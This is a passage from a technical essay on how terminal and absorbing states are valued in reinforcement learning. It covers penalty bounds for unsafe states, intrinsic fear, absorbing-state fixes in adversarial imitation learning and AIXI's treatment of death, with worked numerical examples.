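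The penalty calculation has to allow for a delay between an unsafe action and the unsafe state it leads to. For example, a car heading for a pedestrian too fast to stop may go on earning reward for several steps, even though no action can prevent the collision. The designer needs only an upper limit H on the number of steps in this delay, and doesn't have to identify the states from which an unsafe state is unavoidable.

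### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose every reward in the task lies between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max on each of H steps, followed by −C forever. Its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for good and earn at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if this second amount is larger than the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

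C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With no terminal penalty (C = 0) and a positive r_max, lost reward is a sufficient deterrent when γᴴ > 1 − r_min/r_max. If rewards lie between 0.5 and 1 and γ = 0.99, γᴴ must be above 0.5, which holds for delays of up to 68 steps. At H = 10, a doomed agent can collect at most 9.6, while a safe one collects at least 50. Avoiding the catastrophe would still be better even if the catastrophe state gave a reward of 0.44 per step. At H = 100, the doomed agent can collect 63.4, which is more than 50, so the guarantee fails without a penalty of at least 0.366 per step.

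The formula gives these minimum penalties per step at γ = 0.99:

| Longest delay H | Rewards between 0.5 and 1 | Rewards between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None needed | 0.11 |
| 50 | None needed | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 75 | 151 |

The right-hand column never reaches zero, however short the delay, because a safe agent might earn nothing forever, and then even one step of reward before the accident is a gain. Negative rewards raise the required penalty further and can make ending the episode attractive in itself, which is why *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) requires every reward term to be non-negative.

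A task may need a much smaller penalty than the formula gives, because the formula compares the highest possible return of a doomed agent with the lowest possible return of a safe one. If careful driving earns 1 per step, a safe agent's return is 100, and no doomed agent can match that, however long the collision takes to happen. The formula is exact only where unsafe behavior earns the maximum reward and safe behavior earns the minimum, for example where speeding earns 1 per step and careful driving earns 0.5.

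The published proof contains a small slip. Thomas and colleagues define their limit as the number of steps from an irrecoverable state to the accident, but the proof counts from the unsafe action, one step earlier. A delay measured by their definition therefore needs 1 added to it. This correction hardly matters in practice. For a delay of 100 and rewards between 0.5 and 1, it raises the minimum penalty from 0.366 to 0.380.

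*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) applies the same idea to violations that don't end the episode, such as a car running a red light. After a violation, a monitoring program replaces every reward with a fixed amount, either zero or negative, until the recording ends, so the penalty depends on the time left. With normal rewards of 1 and a fixed amount of −1, running the light lowers the return by 200 in a task that never ends (at γ = 0.99), but by only about 19 when ten steps remain. Using such a monitor with a time limit brings back the Last Moment problem, unless the learner bootstraps at the limit and the critic's input shows whether a violation has occurred.

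### Imagined accidents

A penalty alone doesn't stop an agent from having accidents while it learns. To reduce these accidents, Thomas and colleagues' program trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state. It uses the ensemble to simulate ten steps ahead from recorded states, then trains the critic on a mixture of real and simulated steps. When a simulated path reaches an unsafe state, the program assigns that state a value of −C/(1 − γ). It recalculates C after every episode from the smallest and largest rewards so far. With H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about a tenth of the largest reward per step, which gives an unsafe state a value of −10.6.

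They also proved a guarantee for imperfect predictions. It assumes that the model outputs a set of possible next states that always includes the real one, and that the learner plans for the worst state in the set. The guarantee doesn't cover the program they tested, which uses the average of the predictions because planning for the worst made it too cautious to explore.

The experiments used four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a HalfCheetah whose head must not touch the ground. Thomas and colleagues removed the survival bonus from the rewards of the three robots that have one, because losing it already penalises falling, as in Walker2D. Over five runs per method, the new program earned similar or better returns than four safety methods that don't learn a model, with a fraction of their violations. The same program with C = 0 learned about as quickly but had more violations. When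 the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

The comparison with C = 0 is the most informative for judging the penalty because the two programs are otherwise the same. It shows that with termination alone, some accidents were still worth risking, or at least the agent was slower to learn that they weren't.

Some current work takes less care over the final reward. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies robots with a recovery controller that can take over during training, reports the reward each robot gets on the step when it fails. HalfCheetah gets an explicit penalty of 1, and Go1, a four-legged robot, gets zero. Ant still gets its usual bonus of 1, minus control and contact costs, so the only deterrent to falling is the loss of later bonuses, worth 99 at γ = 0.99.

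### Doomed long before the accident

Massiani, Heim and colleagues studied the same problem with a one-off penalty in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). They call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from there forever, and unviable if every policy eventually fails. When the agent fails, it receives a penalty p and moves to an absorbing state with no reward, so this has the same effect as a penalty of C = p(1 − γ) on every step from then on.

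A finite penalty is provably enough if there is a limit T on how long an agent can delay a failure that has become unavoidable. If the penalty exceeds a certain threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and achieves as high a return as any safe policy could. In theory, raising the penalty further has no effect, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

The threshold can be very large, though, because the agent discounts the penalty over the whole time it takes to fail. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 152 received 500 steps from now has about the same weight as losing one point now. With rewards between 0.5 and 1, the one-off penalty from the earlier formula is about 37 for a delay of 100 steps and about 7,500 for a delay of 500. The required penalty grows exponentially with T, and it grows faster when γ is lower. At γ = 0.999, with the same rewards, a 500-step delay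 requires no penalty.

A longer horizon doesn't always lower the minimum penalty needed to deter failure. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf gets a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the reward is 0. If it drives off the near edge, it gets +1 per unit of time until it hits the floor and breaks. Crossing the shelf takes five units of time and falling takes one. The horizon is τ, and γ = e^(−1/τ) per unit of time. Their formula gives a minimum penalty of 59 at τ = 0.2, because the penalty is heavily discounted by the time the robot hits the floor. The minimum falls to 4.4 at τ = 1 but rises to 5.4 at τ = 10, because the negative rewards from the long crossing are then discounted much less.

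They also calculated thresholds for a simplified satellite, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, using a very short-sighted γ of 0.6. When the satellite got a reward of 1 for being near the right height, regardless of its speed, it could collect reward on its way to a crash, so the penalty had to be at least 111. This is less extreme than it looks, because discounting over nine steps reduces 111 to about 1.1. With a different reward, which was lower at high speed and when the thruster was used, the penalty had to be at least 136. But when the satellite was rewarded only for resting at the target, any positive penalty was enough. So the need for a large penalty often reflects a mistake in the reward, and fixing the reward may be easier than finding the right penalty.

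Massiani and colleagues also recommend applying the penalty at the earliest sign that failure is unavoidable. The satellite program should therefore apply it as soon as it can tell that a crash is inevitable, without waiting for the impact. At γ = 0.99, detecting the failure 100 steps after the mistake instead of 500 reduces the discounting of the penalty from 152-fold to less than threefold.

### When no policy is perfectly safe

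Both proofs assume that a safe action always leads to a safe state, which isn't certain for most real machines. A robot on ice can choose every step well and still fall, in which case no state is viable in the strict sense. The designer can still look for the policy with the lowest probability of ending in an unsafe state.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define safety in this way. Their setting has no discounting, and every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe absorbing state. They propose what they call the Minmax penalty, a one-off reward for entering an unsafe state:

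(r_min − r_max) × D/K

or r_min, if that is lower. D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, from any state and under any policy that is sure to end it. K measures how much control the agent has. It is the smallest difference that switching between two policies can make to the probability of a safe end, taking the state where the difference is greatest. K is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance takes over. A long task needs a larger penalty because the agent may want to cut it short. A random one does too, because a better choice only slightly improves the odds.

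The paper's small example has a start, a goal two steps away and an unsafe state one step away in the other direction. Every step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent does best to enter it, for a return of −1 instead of −2. A terminal reward below −2 makes the goal the better choice. The formula gives the same threshold with D = 2 and K = 1.

Now suppose each move from the start goes the wrong way with probability 0.25, and the agent gets stuck for a step with the same probability when it is halfway to the goal. D is still 2, K falls to 0.5, and the Minmax penalty is −4. The safest policy still ends in the unsafe state a quarter of the time, and no penalty can change that. With a terminal reward of −3, the agent already prefers the safer action, because heading for the goal has an expected return of −2.5 and heading for the unsafe state −2.83. The actual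 threshold is about −2.33. This contradicts the statement by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that any terminal reward above the Minmax penalty leads to unsafe behaviour. The Minmax penalty is better read as a sufficient penalty than as the smallest penalty that works.

Nobody can calculate D and K for a realistic task, because both depend on every possible policy. The practical version sets the penalty to the critic's lowest estimate so far minus its highest, which amounts to assuming K = 1. In a random environment, each accident lowers the value estimates of nearby states, which increases the penalty for the next accident. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this increase to make up for the missing K, and their published procedure sets no limit on it.

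The researchers first tested the method on a grid with a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time, and averaged the results over 70 runs. With fixed penalties between 0 and −5, agents ended up in the lava when the penalty was small and took longer to learn when it was large. The automatic penalty was a good compromise, and it grew as the researchers made the grid more random. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Three standard methods, two of which explicitly limit accidents, earned high returns, partly by rushing towards the goal, but kept colliding. The automatic penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return somewhat.

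### Two meanings of safe

A penalty that guarantees safety in a deterministic task doesn't necessarily minimise risk in a random one, because the safer action sometimes leads to an accident too and incurs the same penalty. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension for this case. They call an action safe if some policy can keep the chance of ever having an accident below p, and they assume that any other action leads to an accident within H steps with probability at least q. A penalty can satisfy their inequality only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they note that q can't be greater than p under their definitions, so no penalty satisfies the inequality as stated.

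The extension works if the risks are far enough apart. Suppose every action either keeps the risk below 10% or leads to an accident within ten steps at least 90% of the time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula requires a penalty above 0.26 per step, compared with 0.11 in the deterministic case. The guarantee doesn't cover a choice between a 10% risk and an 11% risk.

A designer may also accept a small risk in return for more reward, but Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty is poorly suited to this. In their example, the agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take a reward of 1 and fail. With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the best policy takes the reward 10% of the time. If a penalty replaces the limit, the best policy always takes the reward when the penalty is below 10 and never takes it when the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all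 policies are equally good, including always failing, so no penalty makes the agent prefer to take the reward 10% of the time.

An unlimited penalty causes a different problem. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason within a strict budget, makes the penalty on infeasible absorbing states grow without limit, so the expected return of any policy that might enter one goes to minus infinity. If at least one policy always stays within the budget and has a finite return, the best policy has no chance of going over. If there is no such policy, every policy is worth minus infinity, and a small risk can't be distinguished from a large one. The paper treats this as a sign that the budget is impossible, which is reasonable for a budget. But a robot on ice may have no completely safe way to walk, and policies for it still need to be compared by how likely they are to make it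 fall.

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) reports a Hopper test of a critic trained only to estimate the probability of staying safe, without the task reward. The training target was 0 after a fall and otherwise the critic's own estimate for the next state, without discounting. The trained network classified every state as unsafe. Without discounting, any constant estimate satisfies the rule for steps that don't end in a fall. The falls pushed the estimates towards zero, and nothing in the data pushed them up. To counter this, the paper adds a set of target states with a known value of 1.

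### Quantities the designer does not have

Each of these formulas needs a number that the designer usually has to guess. Thomas and colleagues assume a limit on the delay, but they tried only 5 and 10 steps and chose 10 because it worked slightly better. Massiani and colleagues say that the inputs to their formula are often hard to obtain, and they present it mainly as a guide to how the penalty should change with the task. With rewards between 0 and 1, assuming a delay of 10 steps gives a penalty of 0.11 per step, but if the real delay is 100 steps, the penalty may have to be 1.73.

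Later methods estimate some of the missing numbers during training. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the formula from Thomas and colleagues without learning a model of the environment. The method estimates the range of rewards from experience and uses a second critic, trained to predict accidents, to reduce positive rewards for risky actions. The paper reports considerably fewer violations than six other methods in seven simulated robot tasks, with higher or competitive returns. The program still needs the delay H as an input.

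*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses the same bound for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings. It caps the critic's estimates for unsafe actions and for actions the recordings don't cover, instead of adding a penalty to the data. The cap is r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ, which is the limit on C from Thomas and colleagues with its sign reversed. This is a sensible way to handle the wreck, which has no recorded steps out of it, because it replaces the critic's unsupported estimate with a deliberately low one. The drawback is that it also lowers the estimates for harmless actions that weren't recorded.

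### What a large penalty does to learning

Choosing a huge penalty to allow for uncertainty about H does no harm in theory if the agent has exact values, but it can cause problems for a neural network, which has to fit the penalty and the ordinary rewards with the same parameters. If most states are worth between 50 and 100 and a few are worth −7,500, small errors near the boundary can outweigh the differences in value between good and mediocre behaviour. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. They also say that their proof doesn't hold for networks, where changing the value of an unsafe state also changes the values of safe ones.

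Many current algorithms, including soft actor-critic, also reward the policy for keeping its choices random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty then makes the policy perfectly safe, because the best policy gives every action some probability. Raising the penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. For example, if a fatal action's value is lower than the safe action's by ten times the weight on randomness, the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to choose it. An agent that faces this choice on each of 1,000 steps still has about a 4% chance of taking the fatal action at least once. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, though, the most likely action in every viable state is safe, and engineers often use only that action after training.

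The same work tests how the penalty interacts with the weight on randomness. In a grid with a cliff, more weight on randomness required a larger penalty, and enough weight could overcome any fixed penalty. When the penalty was sufficient, randomness kept the most likely path further from the edge, because fewer safe actions were available there. In a pendulum task with a penalty of 90 for tilting past 90°, agents trained with more randomness leaned less far and coped better with disturbances. Hopper, with a penalty of 500, also became harder to knock over, but it moved more slowly. At higher settings, some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected its bonus, much as Walker2D did with a survival bonus of 5.

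Standing still is a mild version of a more general failure, in which the agent learns that doing nothing is the best way to avoid a penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this failure for a learner that may decline to act and is penalised for errors. If the losses from errors outweigh the gains from correct actions, the learner does better by always abstaining. Designers often add a second term to keep the policy close to its starting point, but the gradients of both the reward and this term are multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the probability of acting. This factor falls from 0.25 at s = 0.5 to about 0.001 at s = 0.001, so both have almost no effect once the learner has nearly stopped acting.

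Ending the episode when an accident happens can also stop an agent from learning anything useful. In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm had to reach a target among pillars, and a collision ended the episode. Without an extra reward term to keep it away from the pillars, the arm ended up colliding in 100% of episodes. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one. This made it possible to compare the methods, but a collision no longer cut off future reward. An arm that cuts through a pillar in five steps receives a total penalty of 1 and continues to the target, so the collision is no longer catastrophic.

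### Forgotten catastrophes

Even a penalty of exactly the right size deters an agent only while the critic's value estimates reflect it. An agent that learns to avoid accidents stops producing examples of them. Old examples disappear from the replay buffer or become a tiny fraction of it, and the network's estimates for dangerous states drift as it trains on other data. Eventually the agent may try the fatal action again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to retain what it learned about avoiding them.

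Adventure Seeker is a very simple task designed to isolate the effect. A player starts on a hill somewhere between positions 0.25 and 0.75 and moves left or right by about 0.01 per step, with some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it is best to stand near the top, at position 1. But if the player passes either 0 or 1, they fall off and the episode terminates. A good policy moves right when the player is below some height and left when the player is above it.

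A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action with a neural network, quickly found a good policy. With more training it collapsed into always moving right, and it kept falling off the hill periodically for as long as it trained. Once the network had learned to avoid the edge, it encountered almost only safe positions, where higher is better, and it extended that pattern over the cliff. The size of the penalty doesn't explain the falls, because a player who falls already loses a long stream of positive rewards. A DQN also kept dropping the pole at a constant rate in Cart-Pole, a standard balancing task.

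Their remedy, intrinsic fear, stores the memory of accidents separately. When a catastrophe occurs, the program puts the last few states before it into a "danger" buffer, and it puts states from further back in a "safe" buffer. A second network trains on equal numbers from both, however rare accidents have become, and learns to estimate the probability F that a catastrophe is close. The DQN's target then becomes

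y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best next action and λ sets the strength of the fear. (Their formula leaves out the discount factor.) After a catastrophe the target is r − λ. The penalty therefore starts several steps before the accident, while the agent can still turn back, and the network that supplies it never stops seeing accidents.

In Adventure Seeker, with λ = 40 and a danger zone of five steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a danger zone of 20 steps. With five, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing, apparently because the fear signal arrived too late for the agent to save the pole. This is another form of the irrecoverable state described by Thomas and colleagues, and here too the designer has to know roughly how many steps before an accident it becomes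 inevitable.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophic steps more often, but this did no better than the standard DQN. They concluded that the danger zone seems to be necessary. That is plausible for tasks where the last step before an accident is too late to prevent it, although they give few details of this test.

The results on Atari games were more mixed. The researchers counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a danger zone of five steps with λ = 0.5. The fearful agents earned more reward in all three games. In Asteroids they also died less often, and in Freeway, where the ordinary DQN never scored, they learned to cross the road. In Seaquest they died about as often as the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent traded lives for points, which a modest λ permits.

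A large λ can also lower reward. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect fear model reduces the average reward per step by at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. With λ = 40, a share of just 1% allows a loss of up to 0.4 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone, and in Adventure Seeker the highest rewards are right next to the edge.

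Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to make an agent fear unsafe states before it had any accidents. The agent had to find a goal along a simulated pavement, and the episode ended without warning or penalty if it stepped into the road. They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences that led to the road and 38 that didn't, and gave the agent a negative reward whenever its recent steps resembled the sequences that led to the road. They varied how close the resemblance had to be to trigger this negative reward.

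Episodes lasted 129 steps on average with a low fear threshold and 135 with a middle one, compared with 115 for PPO without fear. The maximum was 150. The agents survived longer but hardly ever reached the goal. No version with fear averaged a task reward above 0.001, while an earlier method that started from a known good policy reached 0.769. An older form of fear, based on single images instead of sequences, shortened episodes to 61 steps. It produced a small negative reward on every step, wherever the agent was, and these rewards stopped when the agent stepped into the road.

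## Imitation rewards that make ending good or bad

A terminal state worth zero is a loss only if the agent would otherwise have earned more than zero. If it would have earned less, as on the simulated pavement, reaching that state is a gain. Designers who write rewards by hand can see whether they are positive or negative. In imitation learning, a network derives the rewards from examples of expert behaviour, and their sign can depend on a formula that somebody chose for other reasons.

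Setting the value after termination to zero is also only a convention. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) mentions an alternative in which a terminal step with reward r is worth r/(1 − γ), as though the last reward continued forever. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut that wrecks the machine for a one-time reward of 4 would be worth 400.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, as explained earlier, adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If an episode ends after N steps and everything later counts as zero, the return includes only N copies of c:

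c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

(Subtracting γ times the sum from the sum leaves c − cγᴺ, which gives the formula.) For a given constant, the amount an episode gains depends only on its length, so the right constant can reverse the order of two episodes of different lengths.

At γ = 0.99, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of a 10-step episode by 9.6c and that of a 100-step episode by 63.4c. If a 10-step episode that ends in a crash has a return 20 points lower than a careful 100-step run, subtracting 0.38 from every reward gives the crash the higher return.

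The ranking doesn't change if the reward in the absorbing state is also c. Rewards after the end then add γᴺc/(1 − γ), which makes the total c/(1 − γ) for every N.

### Two formulas with opposite signs

Adversarial imitation learning trains two networks, a discriminator and a policy, against each other. The discriminator is trained on steps from expert demonstrations and from the policy, and estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The policy learns by reinforcement learning from a reward that rises with D. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that GAIL and its successors implicitly give absorbing states zero reward, regardless of how the discriminator would score them.

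The discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, so log D and log(1 − D) are both negative. A common reward, −log(1 − D), is therefore positive at every step, and another, log D, is negative at every step, no matter how closely the step resembles the expert's behavior. When the discriminator can't distinguish the two sources, D is 0.5 and the rewards are 0.69 and −0.69.

The positive formula favours survival, even where the expert finishes quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A rival policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for the step to the goal. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so its reward is about zero. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 +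 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour earns 2.44, because it collects the reward for the first step twice. (The paper's own figures use base-10 logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

A log D reward can encourage the agent to end the episode early. Suppose a walking robot imitates the expert so well that D is 0.5 on every step. A long walk is then worth about −69. If the robot throws itself to the floor, D might drop to 0.01, but the robot receives the resulting reward of −4.6 only once, because the episode then ends. Even if D were 10⁻²⁰, the fall would be worth −46 and still be the better choice.

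A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It can be positive or negative, but most rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### A learned reward for the absorbing state

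Their fix gives the discriminator data about what follows the end of an episode. The program appends a number to every state, which is 0 during the episode and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. Whenever an episode in the expert's or the agent's recordings reaches a terminal state, the program redirects the last step to the absorbing state and adds a step from that state to itself. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert tends to reach the absorbing state, and that state's reward comes from the same formula as any other state's.

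If the expert never falls, all the absorbing steps come from the agent, so D is low there and falling lowers the return. If the expert finishes by reaching a goal, the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour, so arriving early raises the return. In the three-state example, a reward of 0.69 per step after the end adds 1.35 more to the expert's route than to the detour, which is enough to overcome the detour's lead of 0.66 if the other rewards stay the same.

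Kostrikov and colleagues also tried computing the value after the end directly, as γr/(1 − γ), and found this much less stable. *RAPID* found the opposite for drones. The likely reason is that *RAPID* uses a fixed reward for the absorbing state, while Kostrikov and colleagues use a reward from the discriminator, which keeps changing. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies each change by 99.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers removed all learning from the expert by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step. They trained Hopper, the one-legged robot, with the reward −log(1 − D), which was then a constant 0.69 for each step it stayed up. The agent still scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method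 has learned from its demonstrations.

The same formula failed in two simulated tasks where speed mattered. A robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in the first task and push one block next to another in the second. People recorded 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. The agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour without the repair, but learned quickly with it.

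Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the absorbing-state repair on a much larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, as one of more than 50 design choices across over 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behaviour. On those tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives when the absorbing state was switched off, but this advantage disappeared when it was switched on. They call the explicit absorbing state crucial wherever episode lengths vary.

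*SQIL* (2019), however, concludes that assuming zero reward at absorbing states neither helped nor hurt its method much. Its experiments included both tasks where ending is always bad and tasks where success requires ending. The small effect may be because the method uses fixed rewards of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the agent's own. Ending then has the same reward as an ordinary step by the agent, so the zero does little to favor or discourage it.

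### Imitation methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still need some correction, but many designers avoid the problem by making all episodes the same length. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this for comparing algorithms. Fixed-length episodes also help with catastrophes, because a robot that falls at step 100 stays on the floor for the remaining steps while the discriminator compares it with an expert who is still walking.

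Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model invent new reward formulas and kept those that produced the closest imitation. Their starting set included one formula that is always positive and one that is always negative. They fixed episodes at 1,000 steps for the simulated robots, but not for a set of small arcade games, where fixing the length significantly reduced performance. They ran the search on one of those games, Space Invaders. Some of the winning formula's success in the games may therefore come from survival bias, although this can't explain its results on the robots.

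In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. Their reward compares an action's probability under a policy that imitates the expert with its probability under random choice, so actions the expert would take get a positive reward. Because success ends the task, an agent that gets a positive reward for every expert-like step would do best never to finish. To prevent this, they subtract the highest reward in the demonstrations and clip any reward that is still positive. The full method raised the success rate on a threading task from 14% to 92%.

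This works because only success leads to the absorbing state. Their critic can output only values between −8 and 0, so an ending worth zero has the highest possible value. If a designer later added a rule that stops the episode when the arm smashes a mug, and also assigned that ending zero, smashing the mug would have the same value as finishing the task.

A related error appears in methods that learn to reach goals without a reward formula. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns the relative frequencies of the future states that follow an action, and so ignores how much of the future a failure has removed. At γ = 0.99, an agent that crashes after 10 steps has only 9.6% of its full discounted future, but the critic treats that fraction as the whole. The paper shows that this leads to systematic overestimation. Its correction weights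 the critic's training by the fraction of the discounted future that remains and subtracts a corresponding penalty when training the policy. This improved both survival and goal-reaching.

### Death for an ideal agent

The same dependence on the zero point appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected return. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing.

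They prove that any policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where the missing probability leads to an absorbing state with zero reward. Nobody chose that zero; it follows from how the agent computes value. Two theorems then cover an agent that knows its true environment, assuming that at least one available action has a value other than zero:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death.
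- If rewards are bounded and always negative, it takes such an action whenever there is one.

Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

Both theorems concern certain death. When actions only risk death, subtracting a constant from every reward can change the agent's preference even if all the rewards stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky one gives 2, but half the time the agent dies before receiving it. If rewards are discounted by half at each step, with weights that add up to 1, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 and 1.4. Always playing safe is then worth 0.4 and always taking the risk is worth 0.47, so the agent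 prefers the risk.

Martin and colleagues also studied agents that have to learn about their environment. AIXI's estimate of its probability of death, on the path it follows, goes to zero over time even if the true risk is substantial. The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and that the agent also considers a safe twin, which produces the same observations but never kills it. Each step the agent survives is evidence for the twin. If the risk is 10% per step, surviving ten steps cuts the odds of the risky version to 35% of what they were, and only the agent's death would correct this. The agent can still keep believing that a cliff is deadly if it never goes near it. An episodic learner is better placed because resets let it learn from episodes in which it died.

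The researchers tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that real agents may not behave like their ideal ones.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability means death. They propose reading it as ignorance about what comes next, and consider a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this rule gives the same values as the death interpretation. In their example the lowest reward is 1, so the rule assumes a reward of 1 per step after the missing observation. The perilous policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. A pessimistic rule therefore protects the agent only if the range of rewards includes something as bad as the actual harm. Wyeth and Hutter also say that their interpretation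 doesn't inherently justify pessimism.

### Before a terminal state can represent harm

A designer first has to put the terminal state's value on the same scale as the other rewards. The penalties in the previous section are correct only for a particular zero point, so the terminal value has to change whenever the zero point changes. For example, an accident worth −100 deters an agent whose careful work is worth 50. If someone later subtracts 2 from every ordinary reward, careful work falls to −150 at γ = 0.99, and the accident no longer deters the agent.

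Rewards learned from human preferences may have no definite zero point. When people compare pairs of recordings of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) warns that many episodic tasks are vulnerable to this ambiguity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addresses it by adding steps from the absorbing state to itself, with zero reward, to the training data. This ties the learned rewards to a known value, but the designer still has to decide whether zero is low enough for a wreck.

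Extra rewards meant only to speed up learning need the same care. A standard technique gives each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on each step. Over n steps, the discounted sum of these additions is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the first term can change the best policy because it depends on where the episode ends. If Φ measures closeness to a goal, a robot that crashes beside the goal keeps nearly the full bonus. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state removes the problem.

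Success and harm also need separate terminal states, or at least separate values. In the fix by Kostrikov and colleagues, all absorbing states are identical, with zeros everywhere except the marker. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the learned reward for the absorbing state may be high, and an agent that crashes then receives it too. The discriminator can penalise only the steps before the crash.

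*RAPID* reports a similar problem with drones, where both arrivals and collisions end the episode. The method it builds on, *LS-IQ*, gives the absorbing state a reward per step of 2 after the expert's endings and −2 after the learner's, for a discounted total of 200 or −200 at γ = 0.99. The drone received high rewards at terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. The researchers lowered the reward of 2 to 0 and kept the −2. In the densest test forest, their drone flew 40 metres on average, against 19 with *LS-IQ*. The two implementations also computed the absorbing state's value differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the change in rewards.

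## Falling robots and crashing cars that start again

Counting all reward after a failure as zero can also exaggerate the damage. A small car that hits the edge of a test track can reverse, turn and be racing again two seconds later, and the reward it earns from then on should be counted. How much the crash should lower the estimated value depends on how long the recovery takes and whether the car will get the same help recovering once training is over.

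### A car that reverses out of its crashes

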